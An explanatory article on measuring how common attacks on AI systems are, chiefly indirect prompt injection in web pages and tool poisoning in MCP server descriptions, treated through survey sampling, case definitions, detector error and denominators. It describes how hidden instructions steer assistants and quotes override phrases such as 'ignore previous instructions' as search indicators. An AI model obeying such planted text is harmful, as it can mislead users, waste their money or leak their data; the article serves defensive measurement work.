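# Prevalence surveys of rare AI attacks: sampling, detection and what a zero result can rule out

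## What a prevalence survey measures

A prevalence survey measures what share of a defined population has some condition at a given time. Epidemiologists have long used such surveys to study infections in people. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers published prevalence surveys of attacks on AI systems, examining web pages or software registry entries instead of patients. The method is broadly the same in both fields: researchers define what counts as a case, collect a set of units (such as pages, servers or files), examine each one, and report the share affected, which is the prevalence. When an attack is rare, that share is tiny and often zero, and most of the difficulty is in working out what such a result rules out.

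Security research seldom starts with such a count. A researcher builds an attack, shows that it works against a real product, and publishes the demonstration. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) points out that a demonstration cannot show how common the attack is outside the laboratory. Without that information, defenders cannot set priorities and researchers cannot tell a widespread condition from a rare one.

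### Two attacks that need counting

A large language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any web page or file it fetches as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material the model should only read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this. The attacker places instructions in content that an AI system will later read, without interacting with the model directly. In one test, the researchers put instructions on a web page where human visitors couldn't see them, and those instructions could steer the AI assistant in the browser's sidebar when it read the page.

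The other attack concerns tools that AI applications use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting these applications to outside systems such as calendars, databases and search engines. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. Each tool comes with a plain-language description, which the application passes to the model to help it choose among tools. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) described what the company called tool poisoning, in which someone hides instructions in a tool's description that the model sees but the user normally does not. The description can change how the model uses other, legitimate tools even if the poisoned tool never runs.

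### Prevalence and three figures that resemble it

Tool poisoning works well in tests. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried it on 20 model configurations and found that it succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average, and in 72.8% with the most susceptible model, OpenAI's o1-mini. Kraishan then scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry for overt tool poisoning and found none. The two results do not conflict, because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues showed the model a poisoned description in every trial, so their figure is an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model did what the attacker wanted. Kraishan's figure is a prevalence estimate, the share of scanned servers in which the scan found the attack.

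A success rate also depends heavily on who is attacking and under what conditions. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Unlike most real attackers, the competitors could read the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. The researchers therefore warn against reading their results as frequencies of attack in the real world. Success rates also become outdated as models change, while prevalence changes only when somebody adds or removes attacks.

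Incident counts include only the cases that somebody noticed and reported, so ten reports are compatible with ten affected pages or with ten thousand. They also have no denominator, so they can't give a rate. Successful attacks may be especially likely to go uncounted. Dziemian and colleagues required most winning injections to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, since users often look at nothing else.

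Finally, exposure is how often a user or an agent encounters the attack. It can differ widely from prevalence because people and agents visit some units more than others. About half of the servers that Kraishan scanned had no stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site where users star projects they like. One poisoned popular server could reach more people than a hundred poisoned servers with no stars. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular web domains than on lower-ranked ones.

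An invented example shows all four. Suppose 50 of the web's 100,000 recipe pages contain hidden instructions. In one month, AI assistants open recipe pages a million times, but only 200 of those visits are to affected pages, because those pages are obscure. The assistants follow the hidden instructions on 8 of the 200 visits, and users report 3 of the 8.

| Figure | How it comes about | Value |
|---|---|---|
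| Prevalence | 50 affected pages out of 100,000 | 0.05% |
| Exposure | 200 visits to affected pages out of 1,000,000 | 0.02% |
| Attack success rate | 8 visits on which the assistant complied, out of 200 | 4% |
| Incident count | reports received | 3 |

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. If one of the 50 pages rises to the top of a search engine's results, exposure may increase tenfold with no change in prevalence. A better-trained model lowers the success rate. A newspaper story about hidden instructions raises the incident count because it prompts people to look for them.

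The month's damage, 8 hijacked visits, is the number of visits times exposure times the success rate. Prevalence affects that product only through exposure, so a prevalence survey alone cannot measure how much harm an attack does. Its practical advantage is that anyone can download pages and inspect them, whereas few people outside the companies that run AI assistants can see which pages those assistants open.

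### From population to estimate

In an invented example, a consumer group wants to know what share of a country's online-shop pages carry instructions aimed at AI shopping agents on 1 June. The target population is all of the country's online-shop pages on that date. Nobody has a list of them, so the group uses a public web archive that holds 400,000. This archive is the sampling frame, the list from which the group can draw. A computer picks 3,000 pages at random, giving every page in the frame the same known chance of selection, 0.75%. This is a probability sample because each page's chance is known and above zero; the chances don't have to be equal. The group then applies its detector, which is the whole procedure for deciding whether a page is affected, and uses the number of flagged pages to estimate the share.

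Errors can occur at every step of a survey. Survey researchers divide them into errors of representation, which concern the units examined, and errors of measurement, which concern what the examination finds. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* treats total error as the sum of the two.

Coverage error occurs when the frame doesn't match the target population. The archive lacks shops that opened last week. If attackers favour new shops, the rate in the archive will be too low, and drawing 30,000 pages instead of 3,000 will not correct this. A census can also have coverage error. The MCP registry listed 21,643 servers when Kraishan copied it, but he could obtain code for only about two thirds of them. He left the rest out of his denominators instead of assuming that they were clean, so his zero describes the scanned servers and extends to the others only if they resemble those.

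Sampling error is the difference between a sample and its frame that arises by chance. Random selection does not remove this error, but it makes it possible to calculate its likely size. That calculation is not possible for a search-ranked sample, which consists of the first results that a search engine or registry search returns for chosen queries. Pages can also disappear after the group draws the sample but before it downloads them. If 150 of the 3,000 no longer load, the group has examined 2,850 and has to consider whether the missing pages disappeared because somebody took an attack down.

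Measurement error enters when the detector goes to work. A site may even serve a clean page to the group's crawler and a different one to AI agents, a possibility that Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge for their own data, and then no inspection of the downloaded copy will help. But suppose that all 3,000 pages load honestly and that 4 of them truly carry the attack. The group's detector is a plain keyword search. It flags 3 of the 4 affected pages and 30 of the 2,996 unaffected ones. Three ratios describe this performance:

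- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly affected units that the detector flags: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of unaffected units that it leaves unflagged: 2,966 of 2,996, or 99%.
- Precision is the share of flagged units that are truly affected: 3 of 33, or 9%.

Even if a detector correctly clears 99% of clean pages, an estimate straight from its flags would put prevalence at 33 in 3,000, or 1.1%, about eight times the true share in the sample. If a member of the group then reads all 33 flagged pages and discards the 30 false alarms, her reading becomes part of the detector, and its specificity and precision both rise to 100%. Sensitivity stays at 75% because nobody reads the unflagged pages. The count falls to 3 and the estimate to 0.1%.

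The last step, turning the count into an estimate, can go wrong in the arithmetic or the wording. The group might divide by 3,000 when it examined only 2,850 pages, or report a rate for "the web" when it sampled an archive of shop pages. It also has to say how far chance could have moved the result, usually with a confidence interval. For 3 affected pages in 3,000, a standard exact calculation gives a 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.29%.

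That 95% is the confidence level, and it describes the procedure used to compute the interval. Greenland and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if very many groups each drew their own random sample and computed an interval in the same way, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value, provided that every assumption behind the calculation held. People often misread the confidence level as a 95% chance that the true prevalence lies between 0.02% and 0.29%. Any single interval either contains the true value or does not. Assigning a probability to one interval requires a further assumption, used in Bayesian statistics, about which prevalences were plausible before the survey began.

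Greenland and colleagues also object to the claim that the data have "excluded" every value outside the interval. The data exclude those values only in combination with the assumptions behind the interval and the arbitrary choice of 95%. This matters for a survey that finds no attacks, because its main result is an upper bound, the highest prevalence that the data do not exclude at the stated confidence level. An ordinary upper bound accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the sampling frame covers the population and that the detector catches every attack in the sample.

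### Why rare attacks are hard to measure

Suppose that one page in 10,000 carries the attack. A random sample of 3,000 pages will contain no affected pages about 74% of the time. Otherwise, the estimate will be more than three times too high, even if only one sampled page is affected. A sample with no affected pages gives an upper bound on prevalence of about 0.1% at 95% confidence (by the rule of three, 3 divided by the number of units sampled), which in this case is ten times the actual prevalence.

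A larger sample contains more affected pages, but also far more clean pages that the detector can wrongly flag. If the consumer group's keyword search were run without the human reader on a million pages, 100 of which carry the attack, it would flag 75 of those 100 and about 10,000 clean pages. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be genuine. The search's error rates are no higher than before, but its precision is much lower because the attack is rarer.

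Published surveys have the same problem in milder form. Khodayari and colleagues searched a web archive for known injection phrases and got 27,860 matches, of which their review confirmed 12,075. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection also quote these phrases. Kraishan checked 294 of his scanner's findings by hand, across seven kinds of weakness, and judged 165 of them real. For command injection, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the server, he judged only 7 of 42 real. Both detectors targeted conditions that produced at least dozens of matches. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack, a detector that wrongly flagged one clean page in 10,000 would raise about as many false alarms as there are attacks to find.

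## Defining the attack, the unit and the denominator

Counting affected pages requires a rule for what makes a page affected. Epidemiologists call this kind of rule a case definition. CDC's *Lesson 1*, from a training course by the US public health agency, describes it as a set of standard criteria for deciding whether a person has a particular condition. The criteria may also limit time, place and person. In a North Carolina outbreak of listeriosis, a bacterial infection, in 2000, investigators counted only residents of Winston-Salem who fell ill between 24 October 2000 and 4 January 2001, and only if a laboratory had isolated the bacterium from a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood. Two doctors could apply that definition separately to the same patient and reach the same answer. If all health departments use the same definition, a difference between their rates is likely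 to be real rather than a result of how each department classifies its patients.

Researchers who survey the web for indirect prompt injection have so far written their own definitions, and two teams that searched the same web archive used different criteria for what counted as an attack.

### How one survey counted

A single figure in the survey by Khodayari and colleagues depends on many decisions. They worked from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, Çelikkanat, Ostendorff and Stewart (2025) put that month's edition at 2.61 billion pages from 47 million hosts, where a host is a named site such as blog.example.com. Because their computing power and bandwidth were limited, Khodayari and colleagues covered only about half of the archive, 1.2 billion distinct URLs on 24.8 million hosts, which took 50 parallel workers about four weeks.

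There were too many pages to read, so the researchers searched for telltale phrases. They collected wordings such as "ignore previous instructions" from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then swapped in other verbs and objects ("forget past commands"), which gave them 3,963 indicator phrases. A string-matching algorithm that looks for all the phrases in one pass found 27,860 matches on 20,350 pages.

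The researchers reviewed all the matches to remove tutorials and news articles, but did not read each one individually. They accepted every match in HTTP response headers, the technical information that a server sends before a page and that browsers do not display, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. They grouped the other matches by phrase, surrounding text and position, and read a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn which harmless kinds recurred. They gave matches with the same surroundings the same label. Reviewers then opened representative pages in a browser, prioritized hidden text, and read the remaining matches one at a time. Their final criterion was whether the text "functions as an instruction to an automated model or agent" or merely describes, quotes or explains one.

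After this review, 12,075 injections remained, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

| Unit | Affected | Examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 9,676 | 1.2 billion | about 8 per million (1 in 124,000) |
| Host | 285 | 24.8 million | about 11.5 per million (1 in 87,000) |

The 12,075 injections cannot be the numerator of a prevalence, because one page may contain several. The researchers added 3,312 injections from two other sources, Censys and Shodan, for a total of 15,387. These additions do not belong in the rates above because of the denominator.

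The list of search phrases was in effect part of the definition of an injection. In 99% of the confirmed injections, the text was written to replace the model's current task, but this share partly reflects the search, because many of the phrases were variants of "ignore previous instructions". A page that politely asked AI assistants to mention its sponsor would meet the researchers' written criterion, but the search would find it only if its wording matched a listed phrase. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their result as a lower bound on explicit injections in text.

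### Quotations, pranks and notices

Judging a passage by its function, not just its wording, rules out the most common false positive, which is educational material. Such material made up most of the results when Google ran a simple phrase search on Common Crawl for a report published in April 2026. Under this test, the same words count as a case if they are in a hidden line addressed to AI visitors, but not if a tutorial prints them as an example. A security researcher might discuss an injection in one paragraph and plant a working one in the page's source code, so the definition should count any page with at least one qualifying passage, whatever else is on it.

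Quotation marks and code formatting help human readers, but they don't always reach the model. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of their injections on 13 models, presenting each page in four formats. Models followed the injections in 3.9% of trials when the page was reduced to plain text and in 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. The second rate was lower partly because the long raw input made some models fail altogether. A model might therefore follow an example injection in a tutorial if the formatting around it has been stripped out. A survey of attacks can still leave tutorials out, since nobody aimed them at a model, but a survey of all text that might mislead a model would have to include them.

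Whether a model obeys injected text is a poor criterion for counting that text as an attack. In the same tests, models complied in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%), and the rate ranged from 4.2% for small models to 0.6% for closed-source ones. A definition that required obedience would make prevalence depend on the model and turn it into a kind of success rate. Behaviour is a better criterion for some other attacks, such as a tool server that secretly copies users' files to a stranger, which is malicious even if its description looks harmless.

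Reviewers can't always tell whether an injection meets a definition of attack that requires malicious intent, natural as that requirement seems, because they can see only the text, and the same text may have several explanations. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes an attacker who injects malicious instructions. One injection in the data of Khodayari and colleagues tells the model to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Its author may have been joking, or may have wanted to waste the money of companies that copy the site. For 2,632 of the 15,387 injections, or 17%, the researchers could not tell what the author wanted beyond overriding the model's instructions. Google's analysts thought that one apparent attempt at data theft, which Google used as an illustration, looked like a site author's experiment.

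Reviewers can more easily agree on what would happen if a model followed an instruction. The consumer group that wants to survey online-shop pages cares about shoppers, so it could count any instruction that would mislead the shopper, stop the assistant from finishing its task, spend her money or disclose her data. The table applies three possible criteria to the same texts.

| Text on a shop page | Instruction to a model? | Malicious intent? | Harm to the shopper if a model obeys? |
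|---|---|---|---|
| Article that quotes an injection as an example | No | No | No |
| Order to AI crawlers to leave the page out of training data | Yes | No | No |
| Request that any AI filling in the contact form add a code word | Yes | No | No |
| Order to print "cabbage" five million times | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Hidden order to recommend this shop and distrust all others | Yes | Probably | Yes |
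| Hidden order to email the user's passwords to a stranger | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the harm criterion, the group doesn't need a special rule for pranks or site owners' defensive notices. The group leaves out a polite notice about training data but counts one meant to protect the page by making the assistant produce gibberish, because the shopper loses her answer whatever the owner's motive.

Neither criterion works unchanged for every attack. On an MCP server, even an honest tool description serves as an instruction to the model. A survey of tool poisoning therefore needs a narrower criterion, such as whether the description includes instructions to do something outside the tool's stated purpose.

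Researchers can test whether two reviewers apply a definition the same way. Khodayari and colleagues divided the matches among reviewers, cross-checked a random 200 from each reviewer's share and settled disagreements by discussion. They do not report how often the reviewers disagreed, a figure readers need to judge how well the definition works. Suppose two reviewers independently label 200 matches, and both accept 70, both reject 100 and they disagree on the other 30. The number of cases could then be anywhere from 70 to 100, and the upper figure is more than 40% higher than the lower, before any sampling error. Discussion can settle those 30, but reviewers on the next survey won't have heard it, so the written definition should include the reasons for each decision, with the disputed text as an example.

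### How far the definition moves the figure

Khodayari and colleagues labelled every injection in their full dataset by its apparent objective. The "disruption" label includes instructions to produce random or endless output, and "reputation manipulation" covers attempts to promote a product, a source or a job candidate.

| Objective | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| System disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 |
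| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| AI bot identification | 3,096 | 245 |
| Purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data exfiltration (theft of data) | 13 | 10 |
| All injections | 15,387 | 2,042 |

A survey of all instructions to models found 15,387 cases in this material. If it had counted only attempts to steal data, it would have found 13, so the choice of definition alone changes the count by a factor of nearly 1,200.

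An injection could receive more than one label, so the six category counts add up to 20,249 even though there are only 15,387 injections. A reader therefore can't exclude the categories she considers harmless by subtracting their counts. For example, if no injection is labelled both data protection and bot identification, the two defensive categories, excluding them removes 7,189 injections and leaves 8,198. If every bot-identification injection is also labelled data protection, excluding them removes only 4,093 and leaves 11,294. The published totals are consistent with any number in that range, and finding the exact one would require the labels of the individual injections.

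The overlap is even greater among hosts. Disruption appears on 1,864 of the 2,042 affected hosts and data protection on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts (79%) have both. One injection combines both aims by instructing the model to return random numbers and then declaring that anyone who trains an AI on the site gives up their own intellectual property.

Google's analysts sorted what they found into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search-engine promotion, deterrence of AI agents, data theft and destruction, and counted only the last two as malicious. They classed an instruction that lures AI readers to a page of endless text as deterrence. Khodayari and colleagues, by contrast, classed attempts to exhaust a model with excessive text as disruption, which they consider offensive.

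Google reported only one trend, a 32% rise in its malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues cite the rise as a sign that injections in general may have become more common. In their own data, however, the closest categories are data exfiltration and destructive commands, which together make up at most 170 of the 15,387 injections. A rise in such a small share of injections is little evidence that injections overall have increased.

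Epidemiologists use broad case definitions for some purposes and strict ones for others. According to CDC, health officials watching for plague or anthrax prefer a broad definition to avoid missing anyone, while investigators looking for the source of an outbreak prefer a strict one to be sure that everyone they include was really ill. A survey can serve both purposes by recording how certain each case is. For measles, a fever with a rash makes a case suspected, a fuller set of symptoms makes it probable, and a laboratory result or a link to a confirmed patient can confirm it. For web pages, a phrase match could make a case suspected, one reviewer's judgment could make it probable, and a second reviewer who has opened the page could confirm it. The text's apparent purpose should go in a separate column, because reviewers can be certain that a text is an instruction without knowing what it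 is for.

### Pages or hosts

The page rate and the host rate in the Common Crawl data happen to be close, at 8 and 11.5 per million, but they measure different things and can easily diverge. In the full dataset, a request to tell a story about some topic appears on 1,463 pages but only 2 hosts, while an order to repeat a fixed text forever appears on 1,019 pages and 1,018 hosts. The story request is about 40% more common by page count, but the order to repeat is about 500 times more common by host count.

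The better unit depends on who placed the text. For text placed by a site's operator, it is the host, because an operator can add a header to every page with one line in the server's settings. If the site has 50,000 pages, counting pages records that one decision as 50,000 cases, while counting hosts records it once. Header injections make up about half of the full dataset, so this case is common.

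Outsiders write the text on a job board. Imagine a board with 200,000 adverts, each on its own page, 150 of which contain instructions to AI recruiting tools. A host count would record one affected host, as it would if all 200,000 adverts were affected. The page rate, 0.075%, describes the situation far better. If several outsiders can post on one page, as in a forum thread, the individual post may be an even better unit. Khodayari and colleagues found an average of 42 injections per affected host in Common Crawl, which they consider consistent with user-written content on large platforms. A survey that expects injections from both site operators and outsiders can report both the host rate and the page rate, and separately count the cases in headers, which normally only the operator controls.

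Interpreting a host rate also requires knowing how many pages were examined per host, because a host counts as affected if at least one of those pages is. Khodayari and colleagues examined about 48 pages per host on average. A deeper crawl of the same hosts would find more of them affected, even with no new injections. Hosts also don't correspond one-to-one with owners. According to Çelikkanat and colleagues, the 47 million hosts in the October archive belong to 38.5 million registered domains, and some blogging platforms give each customer a separate host name under one domain. On those platforms, an injection by one customer affects only one host, while an injection by one forum user makes the whole forum count as affected. A similar choice arises in surveys of MCP registries, between counting servers and counting tools, since one server may offer twenty tools of which one is poisoned.

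### What belongs in the denominator

Censys and Shodan, the two additional sources, are search engines for internet-connected machines. They scan network addresses, so they can find servers that no link leads to, and Khodayari and colleagues used them to fill gaps in Common Crawl's coverage. But the researchers retrieved only material that matched their indicator phrases. Of the 3,346 matches, 3,312 (99%) passed review. This percentage can't be used to estimate how common injections are among internet servers, because the sample included only material that already looked affected.

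To calculate a rate from these finds, the researchers would need the number of comparable pages in each search engine's index, including those that didn't match, but they report only the number retrieved. Even with the index totals, the result would be a separate rate for a different population.

Dividing the combined totals by the Common Crawl denominators inflates the page rate by about a fifth and the host rate about sevenfold. Affected pages rise from 9,676 to 11,722, and their rate from 8 to about 10 per million. Affected hosts rise from 285 to 2,042, and their rate from 11.5 to 82 per million. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's abstract gives the combined counts in the same sentence as the 1.2 billion URLs and 24.8 million hosts. The objectives in the table above also come from the combined data, so their proportions are not estimates for the web.

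A survey also needs to define "page". Common Crawl publishes separate statistics for page captures, distinct URLs and distinct contents, because the archive may capture one URL twice and two URLs may lead to the same text. Khodayari and colleagues divided by distinct URLs. A survey that merges identical pages when it counts cases must also merge them in the denominator, or its rate will be too low.

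Researchers also need to distinguish units they exclude from units that are not cases. In the consumer group's sample, the 150 pages that fail to load leave the denominator. Suppose that 20 of the remaining 2,850 are articles about prompt injection and another 4 carry the attack. The 20 articles stay in the denominator because the group examined them and found them unaffected, so the rate is 4 in 2,850. Partly examined pages need a rule too. For example, Common Crawl cuts off pages at 5 MiB, so anyone who uses the archive will miss an injection beyond that point.

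Finally, a prevalence needs a date. Common Crawl collected its October pages between the 5th and the 19th, so the rates above describe that fortnight. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026 to see whether the injections were visible, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements had disappeared, or the sites no longer showed them to the researchers' browser. The researchers also checked older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages. Among pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. Many injections therefore last, but this comparison can't show whether prevalence was rising, because it leaves out pages that had an injection in 2024 but no longer had it by October 2025.

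### Fixing the choices in advance

Someone who makes these choices after seeing the data can determine the result, whether or not they mean to. The consumer group should therefore write down its choices before it examines its sample.

| Choice | What the group writes down |
|---|---|
| Definition | Text in a page or its headers that instructs an AI system and that would, if a model obeyed, mislead the shopper, stop the assistant's task, spend her money or disclose her data. Quotations and examples do not count. |
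| Unit | One page, meaning one distinct URL. The group also records the host. |
| Denominator | All sampled pages that load and that a reviewer or the search program examines in full. |
| Date | 1 June, with up to three download attempts that day. |
| Exclusions | Pages that fail to load or arrive incomplete. The group reports how many there were of each. |

Definitions sometimes still have to change. CDC published its first definition of SARS, then a new respiratory disease, in March 2003, based on symptoms, travel and contact with patients. It added laboratory criteria after researchers identified the virus, and revised the definition several more times by June. The group can catch most problems early by testing its draft definition on a few hundred pages excluded from the final sample. If an unforeseen kind of text still turns up later, the group can amend the definition, reclassify every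 page under it and publish the rate under both versions.

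## Choosing the population and drawing a random sample

After writing down its definition, the consumer group can choose its sampling frame. Researchers commonly use a web archive, a ranking of popular sites or a copy of a software registry. These lists cover different populations, and a random sample supports claims only about the population covered by the list it was drawn from.

### What a frame leaves out

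Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated how many web pages contain text that AI systems wrote or edited. They used Common Crawl as their sampling frame because its index lists every page in an archive, which let them draw pages with known probabilities. But the crawler can't reach pages behind logins, content inside apps or sites that block it, so the archive lacks many of the major social media platforms.

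Sites that block crawlers could matter even more in a survey of prompt injection. More than a quarter of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were attempts to protect a site's content from AI systems. Owners who want that protection also have a reason to block crawlers, and a site that blocks them is missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the prevalence estimate.

Common Crawl can also miss servers that no known page links to. Khodayari and colleagues added about six affected hosts through Censys and Shodan for every one in Common Crawl, which suggests that a sampling frame can miss many cases.

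Deleted items are missing too. A Common Crawl archive typically takes about 13 days to collect. If the crawler visits each page once, at a random moment in those 13 days, it has less than a one-in-four chance of catching an injection that stays online for three days. The crawl is acceptable for estimating how many pages carry an attack on a typical day, but it greatly undercounts the pages that carried one at any time during the 13 days. Registries have the same problem, because a copy made today does not contain the malicious tools that moderators removed yesterday.

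Finally, a site can recognise an AI agent and send it text that the archive's crawler never receives. The group can test for this by downloading some of its sampled pages again, with a program that identifies itself as a shopping agent, and comparing the copies. This test won't expose a site that recognises agents by their network address or behaviour.

Even the pages that a crawler can reach do not have equal chances of entering an archive. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) describes how Common Crawl's settings shape its contents. Each host has a budget, and thresholds based on links affect which pages the crawler fetches. The paper models the result as a well-linked core, which every crawl captures, and a shell of other sites, which each crawl captures only in part. Suppose that the core makes up 20% of the web and that a crawl fetches a quarter of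 the shell. Core pages then make up half of the archive. If one in 10,000 shell pages carries an attack and no core page does, the true prevalence is 0.008%, but the prevalence in the archive is 0.005%. Correcting this by weighting requires knowing each page's chance of entering the archive.

Visokay and colleagues found such a difference between well-linked and obscure sites. They estimated that 27.5% of pages on the least-linked domains contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked domains.

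Researchers sometimes narrow the frame further. Khodayari and colleagues distributed the archive's files among their 50 workers in rotation and stopped each worker at 25 million URLs, so the half they covered was not random. It may well resemble the rest, but *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024) reports no earlier work that measured how well single segments of an archive represent the whole. Filters can do more damage. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of the captures. That is reasonable for judging who wrote an article, but a survey of prompt injection that examined only the main text would miss most cases. About 70% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' data were in parts of the response that browsers do not display, such as headers, comments and metadata.

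### Drawing and weighting the sample

In simple random sampling, a computer shuffles the frame and takes the first n of its N pages. Every page has the same inclusion probability, n/N, which is 0.75% for 3,000 pages from an archive of 400,000. The group should save the list and the random seed, the number that determines the shuffle, so that others can draw the same sample. Yan (2026) did this in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* for a survey of the files in which developers write instructions for the coding agent Claude Code.

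Systematic sampling takes pages at a fixed interval from a random starting point. For 3,000 pages out of 400,000, the interval is 133⅓, and the computer rounds each position down to a whole number. Each page has the same chance of being selected as before. If the list is sorted by host, this method spreads the sample over the hosts in proportion to their size. If the list has a repeating pattern, however, the sample can be very unrepresentative. Suppose every shop has 100 pages in the archive, in the same order, and the interval is also 100. The sample will then consist of 4,000 home pages, or 4,000 returns policies, depending on the starting point.

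In stratified sampling, researchers divide the frame into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. They can sample each stratum in proportion to its size, or oversample a stratum where they expect more attacks and then correct for this with weights.

A page's weight is 1 divided by its inclusion probability. If review pages have a 5% chance of selection, about one in 20 enters the sample, and each sampled page has to stand for 20. To estimate prevalence, the group adds up the weights of the affected pages in its sample and divides by the number of pages in the frame:

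estimated prevalence = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the inclusion probability of sampled page i, and yᵢ is 1 if that page is affected and 0 otherwise. When every page has the same probability, n/N, the formula gives the share of affected pages in the sample. The formula requires every page in the frame to have a probability above zero, because weighting cannot correct for pages that could never enter the sample.

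Suppose the group suspects that attacks are more common on pages with customer reviews, because any visitor can post instructions there. The archive has 20,000 such pages and 380,000 others. A proportional sample of 3,000 would include only 150 review pages, so the group draws 1,000 review pages and 2,000 others.

| | Review pages | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the frame | 20,000 | 380,000 |
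| Pages in the sample | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Inclusion probability | 5% | 0.53% |
| Weight | 20 | 190 |
| Affected pages in the sample | 10 | 1 |
| Estimated affected pages in the frame | 200 | 190 |

The weighted estimate is 390 affected pages out of 400,000, or about 0.1%. Without weights, the group would have reported 11 out of 3,000, or 0.37%, which is too high because review pages make up a third of the sample but only 5% of the frame.

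The one affected page among the non-review pages accounts for almost half of the weighted estimate. If the sample had missed it, the estimate would have been 0.05%. Oversampling review pages therefore improves the overall estimate only modestly. If the rates in the table are correct, the standard error, a measure of the typical chance error, is 0.050 percentage points, compared with 0.057 for a simple random sample of the same size. With 2,500 review pages and only 500 others, it would rise to almost 0.1, because 500 pages would represent 95% of the frame. Oversampling does more to improve the estimate for the review pages themselves, which now rests on 1,000 pages instead of 150.

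Yan used the same technique to make good use of human reviewers. A language model had sorted 4,661 passages into three groups, and the largest held 3,791 passages classified as unrelated to security. Two reviewers read 60 passages from each group, and Yan weighted their answers by group size, so each passage from the largest group stood for about 63. A survey of attacks could form its strata similarly, using a program that needs little compute to sort pages by how suspicious they look. Reviewers would read many of the suspicious pages and a random sample of the rest.

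### Top sites compared with random samples

Security researchers seldom draw random samples of the web. *You Get What You Sample* (Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino, 2026) reviewed 107 papers from 2020 to 2024 that sampled websites. Of these, 87 took the top N sites from a ranking, 7 used random sampling, and 13 combined a ranking with random selection.

To measure the effect of this habit, Zhang and colleagues needed populations for which they already knew the answer. For the first, they crawled the top 500,000 domains on Tranco, a popularity ranking designed for research, and visited up to 250 pages on each. They recorded faulty security headers, problems with encrypted connections, and a flaw that lets outsiders run scripts in a visitor's browser. For the second, they checked the headers of 24.8 million Common Crawl hosts from the same half of the October 2025 archive that Khodayari and colleagues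 searched for injections.

They then drew samples of increasing size from the Tranco data, repeated each random method 50 times at every size, and compared the estimates with the rate for the whole list. The table gives the root-mean-square (RMS) error, which measures typical error with extra weight on large misses, and the largest error in any run, both in percentage points.

| Method | RMS error | Largest error |
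|---|---|---|
| Top N | 2.62 | 8.66 |
| Simple random | 0.24 | 3.16 |
| Systematic | 0.23 | 2.84 |
| Stratified by rank | 0.27 | 6.74 |

The top-N error arises because the faults vary with popularity. At least one fault turned up on 39.3% of the top 10,000 domains, 42.7% of those ranked from 100,001 to 200,000, and 35.3% of those below rank 350,000. A sample that stops partway down the list leaves out the domains with the lowest rate, and top N overestimated the overall rate at 95% of the sample sizes. The direction of the error also depends on the population being studied. When Zhang and colleagues treated the top 10,000 as the whole population and took shorter lists from it, top N underestimated the rate every time, by as much as 10.6 percentage points. A researcher can't correct a top-N result by a standard amount. If the question is only about the top 1,000 sites, however, examining all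 1,000 is a census and has no sampling error.

Some researchers take the top N sites and add a random sample of the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that these hybrid samples inherit the bias of the top sites, and they recommend plain random sampling instead. But they don't describe weighting the hybrid samples, and leaving out weights would produce this bias. Suppose a survey takes the top 5,000 of 500,000 domains and a random 5,000 of the remaining 495,000. If the researcher pools the two groups without weights, the top 1% of the list accounts for half of the estimate. If each top domain gets a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of 99, the top domains account for 1%. Visokay and colleagues similarly took all of the roughly 900 best-linked domains in each crawl, sampled the others, and weighted their results by the number of pages in each group.

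Choosing the wrong sampling frame caused larger errors than choosing the wrong method. Random samples from Tranco gave accurate estimates for Tranco, but those estimates were about 30% below the Common Crawl rate at every sample size. The difference varied by fault. Problems with content-type headers affected 0.44% of Tranco domains and 16.43% of Common Crawl hosts, while weak protection against injected scripts was more common on Tranco, affecting 23.99% of domains compared with 14.69% of Common Crawl hosts.

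Part of the 30% gap seems to come from the denominator. About a fifth of the 500,000 Tranco domains returned no result, because their names did not resolve or their servers did not answer, but the published percentages include them as if they were free of faults. The Common Crawl data contain only hosts that responded. Dividing by the roughly 400,000 Tranco domains that responded would raise the share with any fault from 39% to about 49%, against 55% in Common Crawl, and reduce the gap to around 10%. The very large difference in content-type headers would remain.

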